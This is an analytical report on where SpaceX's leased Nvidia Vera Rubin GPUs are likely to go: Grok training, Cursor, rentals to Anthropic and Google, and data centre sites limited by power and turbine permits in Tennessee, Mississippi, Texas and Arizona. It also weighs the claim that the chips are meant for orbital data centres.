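Anthropic may have since taken more of SpaceX's GPUs. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers its full order in December. That is two and a half times the fee in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic could well be the customer SpaceX did not name in September and have placed a further order as well. If so, and if each extra GPU costs between what Anthropic and Google were already paying, SpaceX would have about a third to a half of its GPUs left.

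### Training Grok 5 and its successors

The leased chips will probably arrive too late for most of Grok 5's training. Musk said in August that Grok 5 should be out before the end of 2026. On 10 November he admitted that Grok 4.8, which SpaceX had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, International Business Times UK, 2026). By mid-February 2027, when that period ends, SpaceX will have received few of the leased chips, if any, so it will have to do most of the training on the Blackwells it already has.

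Grok 5 could easily be delayed again. At a Baron Capital conference in November 2025, Musk said he expected it in the first quarter of 2026. If it is delayed by another few months, SpaceX could use the Vera Rubin chips for the last stages of training. Otherwise the new cluster will be for later versions of Grok 5 and its successors.

Musk hopes to make Grok 5 especially good at engineering by training it on all the data SpaceX has produced over about 25 years. Few competitors have anything similar, but the data won't necessarily help with the office work and programming that most business customers pay for.

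#### What a cluster of 440,000 GPUs is for

SpaceX plans to scale Grok to "multiple trillions of parameters", according to daily.dev's *xAI burned $6.4B last year*, a summary of reporting on the listing documents. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model. Musk said at the 2025 conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, twice as many as Grok 4. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, and SiliconANGLE described it in August as the company's largest model.

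A model of that size doesn't need 440,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for long. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. SpaceX hasn't said how many tokens it will use, but 50 trillion is a reasonable figure for illustration:

6 × (6 × 10¹² parameters) × (50 × 10¹² tokens) = 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 could do 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second in August, when it had about 440,000 Blackwells. The new cluster has the same number of GPUs, and each should be about 3.5 times as fast by Bernstein's figures, so the cluster could do 7.7 × 10²¹ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the run would take about nine days, or less if each token passed through only some of the parameters, as in many large models.

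So SpaceX must plan to use the chips for much more than one pass through a large body of text. Reinforcement learning could use a large part of the cluster. Researchers also run many smaller experiments before they commit to a design, and SpaceX is releasing models quickly. In August, Musk scheduled Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 for release within about a month.

These jobs don't all have to run in one cluster at the same time. If Grok's researchers can't keep 440,000 GPUs busy, SpaceX could lend or rent out part of the cluster between large runs. It has had trouble using its chips fully before. Wccftech's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish-Mash of GPUs* reports that xAI was using just 11% of the computing available at Colossus 1. Most of the chips may have been idle, or the busy ones may have been running far below their theoretical speed. Either way, xAI had a lot to gain from better software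 before it needed more hardware.

### Running Grok and Cursor

Grok had 117 million monthly users at the time of the listing, according to daily.dev, out of 550 million for Grok and X combined. SpaceX owns X, a social network, through xAI. Demand from businesses has grown since the listing. Shotwell said in August that token consumption tripled after the release of Grok 4.5. SpaceX was also adding AI to X's advertising system, which is another use for the same data centres.

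Musk thinks a Grok product may end up using most of SpaceX's computing. Grok Bot is a plausible candidate. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, but that Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue.

Vera Rubin could reduce those costs, since even a small part of the tenfold gain that Nvidia advertises would make each answer considerably cheaper. That gives SpaceX a good reason to run Grok Bot on some of the leased chips, but customers will want them for the same reason. It is also hard to justify using chips for a product that loses money on every user when SpaceX could rent them out at a profit.

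Cursor has a better claim to the chips. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for its maker, Anysphere, in the second quarter of 2026, and by early December it had renamed the tool Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). Cursor was already using Colossus 2 before the purchase closed, and in August Epoch AI listed the site's three users as Cursor, Anthropic and SpaceX's own AI business.

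Cursor needs computing power to train coding models and to run them. Coding agents read large amounts of code, write changes, test them and try again, so one request can use far more tokens than a chatbot's answer. Cursor has paid other developers, including Anthropic, for access to their models. If SpaceX can move those requests to its own model, it keeps the money that would have gone to a competitor. That works only if programmers find the model good enough, since they can easily switch to another tool.

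Musk connected these uses to the new hardware on the August call, saying the capacity coming online would "further benefit the development of Grok", as well as the Cursor acquisition. He was talking about the whole expansion, two months before he announced the $40 billion, and didn't say how many chips would go to Cursor.

### Tesla, Starlink and Macrohard

On the August call, SpaceX's executives didn't mention Tesla, Starlink or Macrohard as users of its data centres, and the company didn't name them when it disclosed the lease. Of the three, Macrohard has the clearest connection to SpaceX's Nvidia chips.

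#### Tesla

Tesla supplies SpaceX's data centres with large Megapack batteries. SpaceX bought $295 million of them in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its total since 2025 to more than $800 million, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Q2 2026* (2026). The batteries help smooth a site's power draw, which swings sharply because thousands of GPUs in a training cluster start and stop work together.

Tesla also needs a lot of computing to train its driving software and its humanoid robot, Optimus, but it has its own Nvidia cluster, called Cortex, at its factory in Texas. In mid-2025 Tesla said Cortex was equivalent to 67,000 H100s. It has presumably grown since then, but that figure is far below the 1.1 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in August 2026. Tesla's cars run the finished software on chips that Tesla designs, and it plans the same for Optimus, so it needs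 data centres mainly for training.

A modest share of the leased chips would make a big difference to Tesla. A tenth of them, about 49,000 GPUs, would provide as much computing power as more than 400,000 H100s, based on estimates from Epoch AI and Bernstein. That makes a deal plausible, but it isn't evidence that the companies have discussed one.

A merger with Tesla would make such a transfer easier. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that SpaceX was considering one, shortly before it bought xAI instead. While the two are separate listed companies, Tesla would have to rent the chips at a price that both sets of shareholders could accept, and SpaceX would normally disclose a large contract, as it did with the Megapacks. If they merged, Musk could assign chips to Tesla's engineers, and outsiders might never find out. Tesla would then compete with Grok and paying customers for the chips. But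 a merger wouldn't increase Tesla's need for computing.

#### Macrohard

Macrohard is a project to build AI agents that could do the work of a whole software company. Musk wrote on X in March 2026 that xAI and Tesla were developing it together. Grok would run on xAI's Nvidia hardware and plan the work. A smaller Tesla model would run on AI4, the inexpensive chip in Tesla's cars, where it would process what is on the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard.

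So Macrohard will probably use some of SpaceX's Nvidia chips, but Musk wanted it to use them sparingly because they cost much more than AI4. If Macrohard became popular, Grok's part of the work could still take a lot of computing, and training would also need data centre GPUs. Musk wrote his post seven months before he announced the $40 billion, so it doesn't connect the project to this purchase.

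#### Starlink

Starlink seems to need very few of these chips. Its satellites and ground stations have their own computers for directing internet traffic. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Starlink was using Grok for customer support, which is a small job for a company with more than a million GPUs.

On the August call, Musk and Shotwell talked mostly about what Starlink could supply to AI, rather than how Starlink would use AI. They expect robots and self-driving cars to need much more bandwidth, which Starlink would sell. The SpaceX data that goes into Grok 5 will presumably include Starlink's engineering data.

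### Renting to Grok's competitors

In November Musk told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that renting out computing now paid better than building Grok, Faisal reports. He wanted them to judge chips mainly by the money each one earns. He warned that a company whose chips don't pay for themselves may fail or have to lease them to others. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk also warned engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs, and that he sidelined some internal projects, including the image and video generator Grok Imagine.

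Both articles put rentals at more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That was too high for the third quarter, when the whole AI segment, which Gerut notes also includes Grok and X, brought in 52%. The claim could be true by December if Anthropic's payments have risen as much as The New York Times reported.

Grok would need to earn much more to pass Musk's own test. At its current revenue per gigawatt, SpaceX would make $18 billion to $21 billion a year by renting out the 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in the planned Grok cluster, and twice that if Vera Rubin chips bring in $30 billion per gigawatt. In 2025, xAI had revenue of $3.2 billion and lost $6.4 billion.

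But a leading model can earn much more than rent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate over $100 billion a year per gigawatt for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a margin above 85% on one recent Claude model, Opus 4.8. If those estimates are right, SpaceX is leaving most of the profit to its customers. If Grok earned a third to a half as much per gigawatt as those companies' models, it would bring in as much as the very high rents SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027, though SpaceX would still have to pay for training.

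But customers pay these prices for the best models, and Musk concedes that Grok isn't one of them. Wccftech asked in June why SpaceX was renting out Colossus 2 if Grok needed it. Renting out Colossus 1 was easier to explain because its mix of GPUs makes it awkward for training, whereas Colossus 2 has the newer hardware that Grok's developers would want.

Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI were probably using about 250,000 of the 550,000 Blackwells at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in late September, which left around 300,000 for Grok, Cursor and any other customers. A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Grok trails its rivals, and Grok might not catch up even if SpaceX kept all the GPUs it leases out for training.

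A more serious objection is that SpaceX is helping its competitors stay ahead. Anthropic can use the rented GPUs to serve more customers and train better versions of Claude, both of which make it harder for Grok to catch up. But if SpaceX refused to rent to Anthropic, it would lose the income straight away. The refusal would slow Anthropic down only while computing is scarce, and Anthropic would probably get some of the capacity elsewhere.

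Musk has done something similar with rockets. He pointed out in August that SpaceX launches satellites for Starlink's competitors at the same price it charges everyone else. That has worked well, but SpaceX risks little by helping them because Starlink is far ahead, whereas Grok is behind its competitors.

Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, asks whether Anthropic and Google will keep renting or build enough data centres themselves. If they leave, SpaceX will have a lot of chips, and Grok may not attract enough users to use them all. Continuing to develop Grok partly insures against that, which is a good reason to use some of the new computing capacity for training even while renting it out earns more.

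Musk doesn't have to decide whether to use the chips for Grok or rent them out when they arrive. SpaceX can rent them out at first on its usual contract terms and take them back if Grok 5 sells well. If Grok 5 disappoints, his rule about earnings per chip suggests that SpaceX would rent out more chips, possibly including part of the Grok cluster.

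## What building sites and power plants show about where the chips can go

SpaceX probably has enough data centre space under construction to hold all the leased Vera Rubin chips, but may not have enough power for them. The buildings it is finishing around Memphis this winter are meant for GB300s, which will use nearly all the electricity available there. A large share of the leased chips will therefore probably go elsewhere, most likely to the campus SpaceX is building near its Starbase rocket site in Texas.

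### How outsiders measure a data centre

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the data centre has to remove. The number of cooling machines in a satellite or drone image, multiplied by roughly how much heat each one removes, therefore gives an estimate of the most computing a site could run. Gas turbines provide a second estimate, because the power output of each model is known. Permits and county records show floor areas, owners and planned extensions, and company filings sometimes give the number of chips.

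Epoch AI combined most of these methods for Colossus 2. In June 2026 it calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. SpaceX's listing documents implied at least 830 megawatts for the GPU servers alone. Adding the other IT equipment gave Epoch AI's published figure of 946 megawatts, only about 11% above the cooling estimate.

SpaceX's own numbers later confirmed an older estimate of the same kind. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on 22 August 2025. They estimated that these provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX's prospectus listed the first cluster there at about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts, so the estimate was within 5%. But the chillers were a poor guide to timing, since Epoch AI thinks the cluster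 came online around mid-October, almost two months after the count.

Combining figures from different dates can cause larger errors. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a June 2026 profile, gives 350,000 GPUs and 450 megawatts for the largest building at Colossus 2. That is less than 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, but a GB300 needs at least 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the rack. The GPU count probably describes a later stage of construction than the power figure.

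Forecasts are much less reliable. In August Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, when it expected the third building to be finished. It expected permanent cooling to support only about 1,390 megawatts, so SpaceX would need mobile coolers for the rest. Less than three months later, Musk announced two more buildings. His plan for the end of December 2026 works out to 2.2 to 2.3 gigawatts of GPUs at Colossus 2, nearly 50% more than Epoch AI projected for two months after that. His schedule may slip, but a reasonable margin of error is about 10% for estimates of what the site can run today and 50% for estimates six months ahead.

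### The buildings at Colossus 2

Colossus 2 began as one converted warehouse in Memphis and has spread across the state line into Southaven, Mississippi. Most of the GPU numbers below come from Musk.

| Building | Place | GPUs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | Memphis | about 330,000 GB200s and GB300s | operating |
| Macroharder | Southaven | 220,000 GB300s | operating |
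| Minihard | Memphis | 220,000 GB300s | built, probably operating |
| Gun Range | Southaven | 220,000 GB300s | under construction, due at the end of November |
| Spam | Southaven | about 200,000, for inference | due in December |

The Macrohard figure is an inference. Musk counted 550,000 GPUs running at Colossus 2 in late September. Subtracting Macroharder's GPUs leaves 330,000, which is close to Measured AI's number. This assumes Minihard was not yet running.

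Minihard went up quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that it began to rise in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 450 to 500 megawatts about five months later. It is almost certainly the third building that Epoch AI expected in February 2027, so that date now looks too late. The GB300s that SpaceX seems to have installed but not yet switched on at the end of September may have been in Minihard.

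#### Whether Gun Range and Spam have opened

There is no report that either building had opened by early December, and Gun Range is probably running late. On 1 September, Southaven's aldermen approved a data building of about 660,000 square feet on 51 acres where the city's police and firefighters used to train (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*). SpaceX gave the city $40 million and 69 acres elsewhere for the land, which is across the road from the company's power plant. The name Gun Range fits the site's former use, and the location fits too.

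Knuhtsen and colleagues put the construction time for Gun Range at about four months. They say that no data hall had started going up at the newest sites by 14 September. Four months from that date is mid-January 2027, six or seven weeks after Musk's date.

Less is known about Spam. Musk announced it together with Gun Range in the last week of October, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026), and *Spam и Gun Range* (ServerNews, 2026) confirms that both are in Southaven. SpaceX could open Spam in December only if construction was well under way before the announcement or if it is converting an existing building, as it did with Macrohard and Macroharder, which were both warehouses.

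#### How much room they leave

SpaceX planned all five buildings around Blackwell chips, so the buildings have little spare room for the leased Vera Rubin racks. If the last GB300s arrived late, SpaceX could install Vera Rubin racks in their place. But a building with enough power for 220,000 GB300s could run only about 130,000 to 140,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. The full lease covers about 490,000 GPUs by the middle estimate, which would fill between three and four buildings of that size.

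Gun Range and Spam together could hold about half the leased chips, but SpaceX plans to install more than 400,000 GB300s there. Putting the leased chips at these sites would help only if the GB300s were delayed or SpaceX sent them to another site.

SpaceX could also replace older chips at Colossus 1, which has about 0.3 gigawatts for computing, enough to power nearly 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. That would make more sense if Anthropic left, because Anthropic currently pays for chips there that SpaceX has already bought. SpaceX would also have to rebuild the halls for much denser racks.

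### Candidate sites for 2027

In early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across SpaceX's sites. Gun Range and Spam account for about 0.8 of that, and Minihard for up to 0.5 if the count still includes it. The remaining 2.3 to 2.8 gigawatts would support roughly 1.8 to 2.5 gigawatts of compute if the count includes cooling and other site loads. The leased equipment needs 1.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, so it should fit into buildings SpaceX had already started, but SpaceX also needs space for other chips arriving in the same months.

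SpaceX could still start more buildings in time. Each takes four to five months to build, so a hall for chips arriving in June might not appear in satellite images until January or February.

Knuhtsen and colleagues have identified more than 9 gigawatts, including the part under construction. The rest is less certain because they also listed, in earlier work for clients, sites that would suit SpaceX whether or not the company had chosen them.

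| Site | Evidence | Size | Leased chips by June 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | operating | about 0.3 GW | only by replacing older chips |
| Macrohard, Macroharder and Minihard | operating, Minihard probably | about 1.4 GW | only by replacing Blackwells |
| Gun Range and Spam | under construction, Spam probably | about 0.8 GW | possible if the GB300s go elsewhere |
| Further buildings in Memphis or Southaven | inferred | unknown | possible, but short of power |
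| Starbase campus, Texas | under construction | perhaps 1.2 to 1.6 GW | likely, if the power is ready |
| Colossus 3, Arizona | filed | 6 GW | very unlikely |
| Terafab data centre, Texas | inferred | unknown | unlikely |

#### Starbase

SpaceX plans to invest $24 billion in a data centre on 444 acres in Brownsville, near Starbase, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* (Giella, 2026). The company says the project has created more than 3,000 construction jobs. Knuhtsen and colleagues published an image of the construction, dated 29 October.

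SpaceX's public figures for the site don't include its computing capacity, but it can be estimated from SemiAnalysis's count of new sites or from the planned investment. By mid-September SemiAnalysis had found more than 2 gigawatts of new sites at Colossus 2 and Starbase combined. If the Colossus 2 part was Gun Range and Spam, at least 1.2 gigawatts is left for Starbase. The $24 billion investment would pay for 1.6 gigawatts at Bernstein's figure of $15 billion per gigawatt for everything except the racks.

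If the $24 billion included chips, it would buy only about half a gigawatt, and the second estimate would be far too high. But SpaceX has put the cost of its 6-gigawatt Arizona campus at $50 billion, which is clearly too little to include most of the chips. The $24 billion for Texas probably leaves most of them out too.

The campus could therefore hold most or all of the leased equipment. It is also one of the few known sites that might have room by June for the Grok training cluster, which needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in one place. If SpaceX fills Starbase with chips from another order to train Grok, the leased chips would have to go elsewhere, possibly to several smaller sites better suited to inference than training.

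Local politics is unlikely to stop the construction. In November Cameron County's commissioners voted against a tax break for the project. SpaceX replied that its proposal would have given the county predictable revenue through payments in lieu of taxes. On 9 December the city of Starbase will vote on a separate ten-year exemption from all city property tax, and two of its three commissioners work for SpaceX. A refusal would make the campus more expensive, but SpaceX was building it before the county voted.

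#### Cochise County, Arizona

The largest site is at a much earlier stage. Tombstone Resources, a SpaceX subsidiary, applied on 30 October for permission to build a campus near Willcox in Cochise County, according to De Leon (2026), in *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*. SpaceX calls the campus Colossus 3, a name Measured AI used in June for Macroharder.

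The county's planning commission votes on 9 December. It doesn't have to follow its planners' recommendation, and public opposition is heavy, according to Davis (2026), in *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox*. An opponent could appeal an approval to the county's Board of Supervisors.

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the commission to wait for state and federal reviews. According to *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (De Leon, 2026), SpaceX replied in a seven-page letter that the vote would decide only whether, where and on what conditions it could build. Other agencies would still have to approve the project before the campus could have power. That is a fair argument for holding the hearing, but it also shows that much remains to be done before the campus can operate.

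SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for the campus, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Upgrades on that scale usually take years, so it would be very hard to run leased chips there by June, even if SpaceX put up the first building in five months. Arizona matters more for the end of 2027, when 6 gigawatts would be almost half of the company's 13-gigawatt target.

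#### Terafab

SpaceX representatives have discussed a data centre with officials in Grimes County, Texas, where the company plans to build the Terafab chip factory. Knuhtsen and colleagues base this on a recording from local filings. They expect SpaceX to rent the data centre to outside customers.

The recording is good evidence that SpaceX is considering the site, but much weaker evidence that a building there could receive chips in the first half of 2027. The factory could also compete with the data centre for power, because SemiAnalysis expects Terafab to need more than 10 gigawatts.

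### The power supply at Memphis and Southaven

Colossus 2 runs mostly on gas turbines at a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven. SpaceX chose on-site power because waiting for a large grid connection would have delayed the site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 27 turbines there in February 2026, with an output of about 495 megawatts. In July they counted 69, with an output of more than 1.2 gigawatts.

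Most or all of those are temporary units on trailers. SpaceX also has a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Measured AI lists 17 of 16.5 megawatts, 16 of 35 and 8 of 50, totaling 1.24 gigawatts. Under an order agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator, SpaceX has to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, so the permanent plant will replace their output and add almost nothing to the total.

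This makes power at the site very tight:

| | Power |
|---|---|
| Supply needed for the 550,000 GPUs running in late September | 1.1 to 1.3 GW |
| Turbines in place in July 2026 | more than 1.2 GW |
| Supply needed for all 1.2 million GPUs planned by the end of December | 2.4 to 3.0 GW |
| Temporary and permanent turbines together | about 2.4 GW |
| Permanent turbines plus the new grid link Musk describes | about 2.2 GW |
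| Extra supply needed for all the leased chips | about 1.3 to 2.5 GW |

The GPUs running in September already needed about as much power as the turbines counted in July could supply, so SpaceX needs new power for almost every GB300 it has added since. In *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, Morales (2026) reported that SpaceX was building a 1.2-gigawatt plant to bring those chips fully online.

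The permanent plant may not be complete this winter. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which supplies many of the turbines, expected in 2025 to have more than 1.1 gigawatts operating for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, including about 240 megawatts at Colossus 1. SpaceX may have sped up the work since then. If it hasn't, both fleets will run together for only a few months, and some GB300s at Gun Range and Spam will have to wait for electricity.

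From July 2027, the permanent turbines and the new grid link would supply 0.2 to 0.8 gigawatts less power than the Blackwells alone need. SpaceX would need still more power for the leased chips, which is the main reason to expect most of them to go elsewhere.

SpaceX has some ways around this. The July deadline is already an extension, so Mississippi might grant another. SpaceX also agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines, according to Measured AI. It can move such turbines to another site, a possibility Knuhtsen and colleagues discuss. But turbines that stay in Southaven until July can't power chips in Texas in the spring.

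#### The grid

Musk wrote on 29 November that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) at 500 kilovolts, which would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News found no confirmation from TVA. In August, TVA's board had approved a request for more than 100 megawatts but did not publish the total. SpaceX has to build the lines and transformers itself, and there is no published schedule.

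The plan is probably real, since Measured AI's June profile already described a substation for 230 to 500 kilovolts on land beside Macrohard. An approval of "more than 100 megawatts" doesn't rule out a gigawatt. But Musk's post gives no date, so counting on the link for chips that arrive in the first quarter would be risky.

#### Batteries

A July satellite image showed 720 of Tesla's Megapack batteries at the site, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. If each is the model Measured AI describes, which supplies about 2 megawatts and stores 3.9 megawatt-hours, together they can deliver 1.4 gigawatts for about two hours. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of storage, or about 1,500 Megapacks.

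These batteries can't replace a missing power plant, because all 5.9 gigawatt-hours would run a full Colossus 2 for only a little over two hours. They are mainly meant to smooth swings in demand, which Musk has put at 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second.

The batteries could, however, help SpaceX get more grid power. TVA approved supply for Colossus 1 on the condition that the site cut its demand by 50 to 80% when the grid is under strain. Such cuts last two to four hours and happen perhaps four or five times a year. If TVA sets similar terms for Colossus 2, the batteries could cover much of each cut, and turbines could cover the rest.

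SpaceX's overall power plans also lag behind its building plans. Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 8 gigawatts of power under Musk's control but more than 9 gigawatts of data centres. Musk plans the reverse, with spare power ready for the chips. He may still achieve that, since SpaceX often finds a site's power supply after construction has begun.

### Lawsuits over the turbines

The temporary turbines are the part of the power supply most exposed to a court ruling. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator decided that they were "mobile sources" and did not need permits, as long as each stayed on its trailer and remained at the site for less than twelve months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has since sued under the Clean Air Act, arguing in effect that SpaceX has built a large power station without a permit.

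By 15 May 2026, SpaceX had 57 temporary turbines at Southaven. According to the NAACP's expert, none belonged to the permitted plant, and only 14 had the catalytic equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The expert estimated that the fleet could emit about 5,300 tons of these gases a year, compared with 423 for the permanent plant. Such estimates usually assume that every turbine runs hard all year, so actual emissions were probably lower, but the difference is large enough to make the pollution complaint credible.

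SpaceX relies on the regulator's exemption, and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supports its position. On 15 June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good, arguing that the case threatened national, economic and energy security. The Department of War said in a declaration that Colossus 2 runs classified work for the military.

The dispute continued after the regulator and SpaceX agreed on the removal date. In September, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reported that dozens of temporary turbines were powering the expansion amid fights over permits and pollution. Mississippi has since upheld the permit for the permanent plant, according to Voltgrid News.

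A ruling that shut down the temporary turbines in early 2027 could turn off about half of Colossus 2. Such a ruling seems unlikely while both the state and the federal government want the plant to run. The agreed deadline is more likely to be the constraint. SpaceX went through a similar transition on a smaller scale at Colossus 1, where it had about 35 temporary turbines in March 2025 and began removing them that May, as grid power and permitted turbines became available.

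SpaceX also faces a lawsuit over noise in Mississippi. It is trying to buy hundreds of homes nearby, which Knuhtsen and colleagues say would ease the complaints and provide housing for construction workers. Buying the homes may resolve complaints from neighbours who want to leave, but it doesn't make the turbines quieter for those who stay.

Opposition could slow the approval of new sites. Charlie Hoots, the only Southaven alderman to vote against the design for the new data building, complained that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished". Harress reports that voters in several parts of the United States rejected data centre projects on 3 November. SpaceX can avoid some of this opposition by expanding on land it already controls, as at Starbase, but it can't do that in Arizona.

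### Whether the new chips could sit idle

When Palihapitiya warned about idle AI capacity, Musk replied that SpaceX has other revenue. That addresses the financing, at least for the leased chips, but the revenue can't get a power plant built by March.

The risk depends on when the chips arrive, and SpaceX has not published dates for each batch. Chips arriving in January or February would be the hardest to place. Gun Range may have only just opened, the GB300s will need whatever new power Southaven has, and Starbase would need both a finished hall and a working power plant. By May or June, SpaceX should have more choice. Its recent buildings took about five months, so even halls started in January could be ready.

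If SpaceX left idle enough chips to fill a building the size of Minihard, it would still owe about $300 million a month for them, out of about $1.1 billion a month for the full lease. It would also lose the income from renting them out, which at its current prices would be more than it owed for them.

SpaceX may be able to postpone a batch of chips if it learns early enough that a building will be late. Postponing would be harder if it learned of the delay after the racks had arrived, for example because of a failed transformer or a court order.

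SpaceX will probably have some idle chips in early 2027, since it seems to have had enough chips waiting in September to fill a building and is now trying to expand several times faster. The idle chips won't necessarily be the leased ones. A Vera Rubin GPU does far more computing per watt than a Blackwell, so where the two share a power supply and the halls can take either, SpaceX would get more computing by running the new chips and switching off older ones. It is less free to switch off Blackwells that customers are renting. Starbase will generate its own electricity and may have no older chips to switch off, and a late power plant there would leave the new ones idle.

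## Whether the chips are meant for data centres in orbit

Almost all of the leased chips will stay on the ground. Apollo described the equipment as part of SpaceX's "terrestrial compute buildout", and SpaceX does not plan to launch its first satellite with Vera Rubin hardware until late 2027, months after deliveries begin. A few of the chips, probably far less than 1%, could end up in test satellites.

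### Where the orbital claim comes from

The idea that the $40 billion would pay for computing in space appeared two days after the first press report of the financing. On 8 October, Greenbaum (2026) wrote in *SpaceX Needs $40 Billion To Buy Chips From Nvidia* that the chips "will be used for SpaceX's Starmind program", a plan for AI data centres on satellites, rather than in ordinary data centres on land. Greenbaum cites no document or executive for this, and the article's only support is that each Starmind satellite is due to carry Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs.

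That part is right, but SpaceX has chosen the same processors for its ground data centres, so the type of chip doesn't show where a batch will go. Greenbaum also wrote before Apollo described the equipment as terrestrial, and before the October earnings call. On that call, Musk forecast about 10 gigawatts of new computing capacity on land in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026).

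The chips are not meant for orbit, but it is easy to think they are, because SpaceX justified buying xAI by the prospect of cheap computing there. SpaceX is also turning campuses where it builds and launches Starship rockets into sites for ground data centres, as Knuhtsen and colleagues describe. Nvidia unveiled its computer for SpaceX's satellites on 1 December, the day SpaceX signed the lease.

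### The plan for a million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites' radio links, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the application, in which SpaceX called the system a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power".

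IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* reports that SpaceX's application proposes using the satellites for large-scale inference (running trained AI models) and other AI applications for billions of users. Lasers would carry data between the satellites and to the Starlink network, which would pass it to the ground. Many of the satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near the poles and can stay in sunlight almost all the time. SpaceX argues that near-constant solar power and low operating and maintenance costs would make computing in orbit cheap.

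SpaceX gave no launch schedule or cost estimate, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Files FCC Plan*. It also asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines, which require an operator to launch half of its satellites within six years and the rest within nine.

SpaceX had no authority to operate the system until 25 November 2026, when the FCC approved part of the application. The approved orbits run from 500 to 1,002 kilometres. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had objected over collisions, debris and possible harm to astronomy. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) lists the FCC's deadlines, which are loose. The table shows them alongside the dates for the leased chips and for SpaceX's Terafab chip factory.

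| Date | Ground chips and Terafab | Orbital plan |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Deliveries of leased equipment begin | |
| Late 2027 | | SpaceX plans to launch the first satellite with Vera Rubin |
| 2028 | Terafab due to start volume production | |
| 2032 | First leases end | |
| November 2033 | | FCC deadline for one working satellite |
| November 2035 | | FCC deadline for 100,000 |
| November 2038 | | FCC deadline for 500,000 |
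| November 2040 | | FCC deadline for the full constellation |

The approval is weak evidence that SpaceX will build a large fleet soon. *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026) points out that SpaceX did not have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to launch. So it can hold the licence for seven years at little cost while it decides whether the idea works.

The FCC also accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only for orbits below 600 kilometres, and nearly all of the satellites would fly higher. SpaceX will presumably have to satisfy the FCC on debris before it can use most of its planned orbits, though a test satellite could fly lower.

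Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, one of the objectors, so he may be inclined to doubt the plan. But SpaceX also warned investors in writing that orbital AI computing was unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report relayed in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

### Whether the rockets could carry them in time

SpaceX plans to launch its first satellite with Vera Rubin in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. If SpaceX kept leased racks for later launches, it would pay about $160,000 a month in rent for each one, based on the middle estimate of 6,800 racks. SpaceX could afford that for a few racks, but it would be very expensive for thousands that earn nothing.

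SpaceX is also short of rockets for a launch on that scale. It intends to use Starship, which Canales says had reached orbit only twice by the start of December. The latest test flight was on 14 November (photograph in Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

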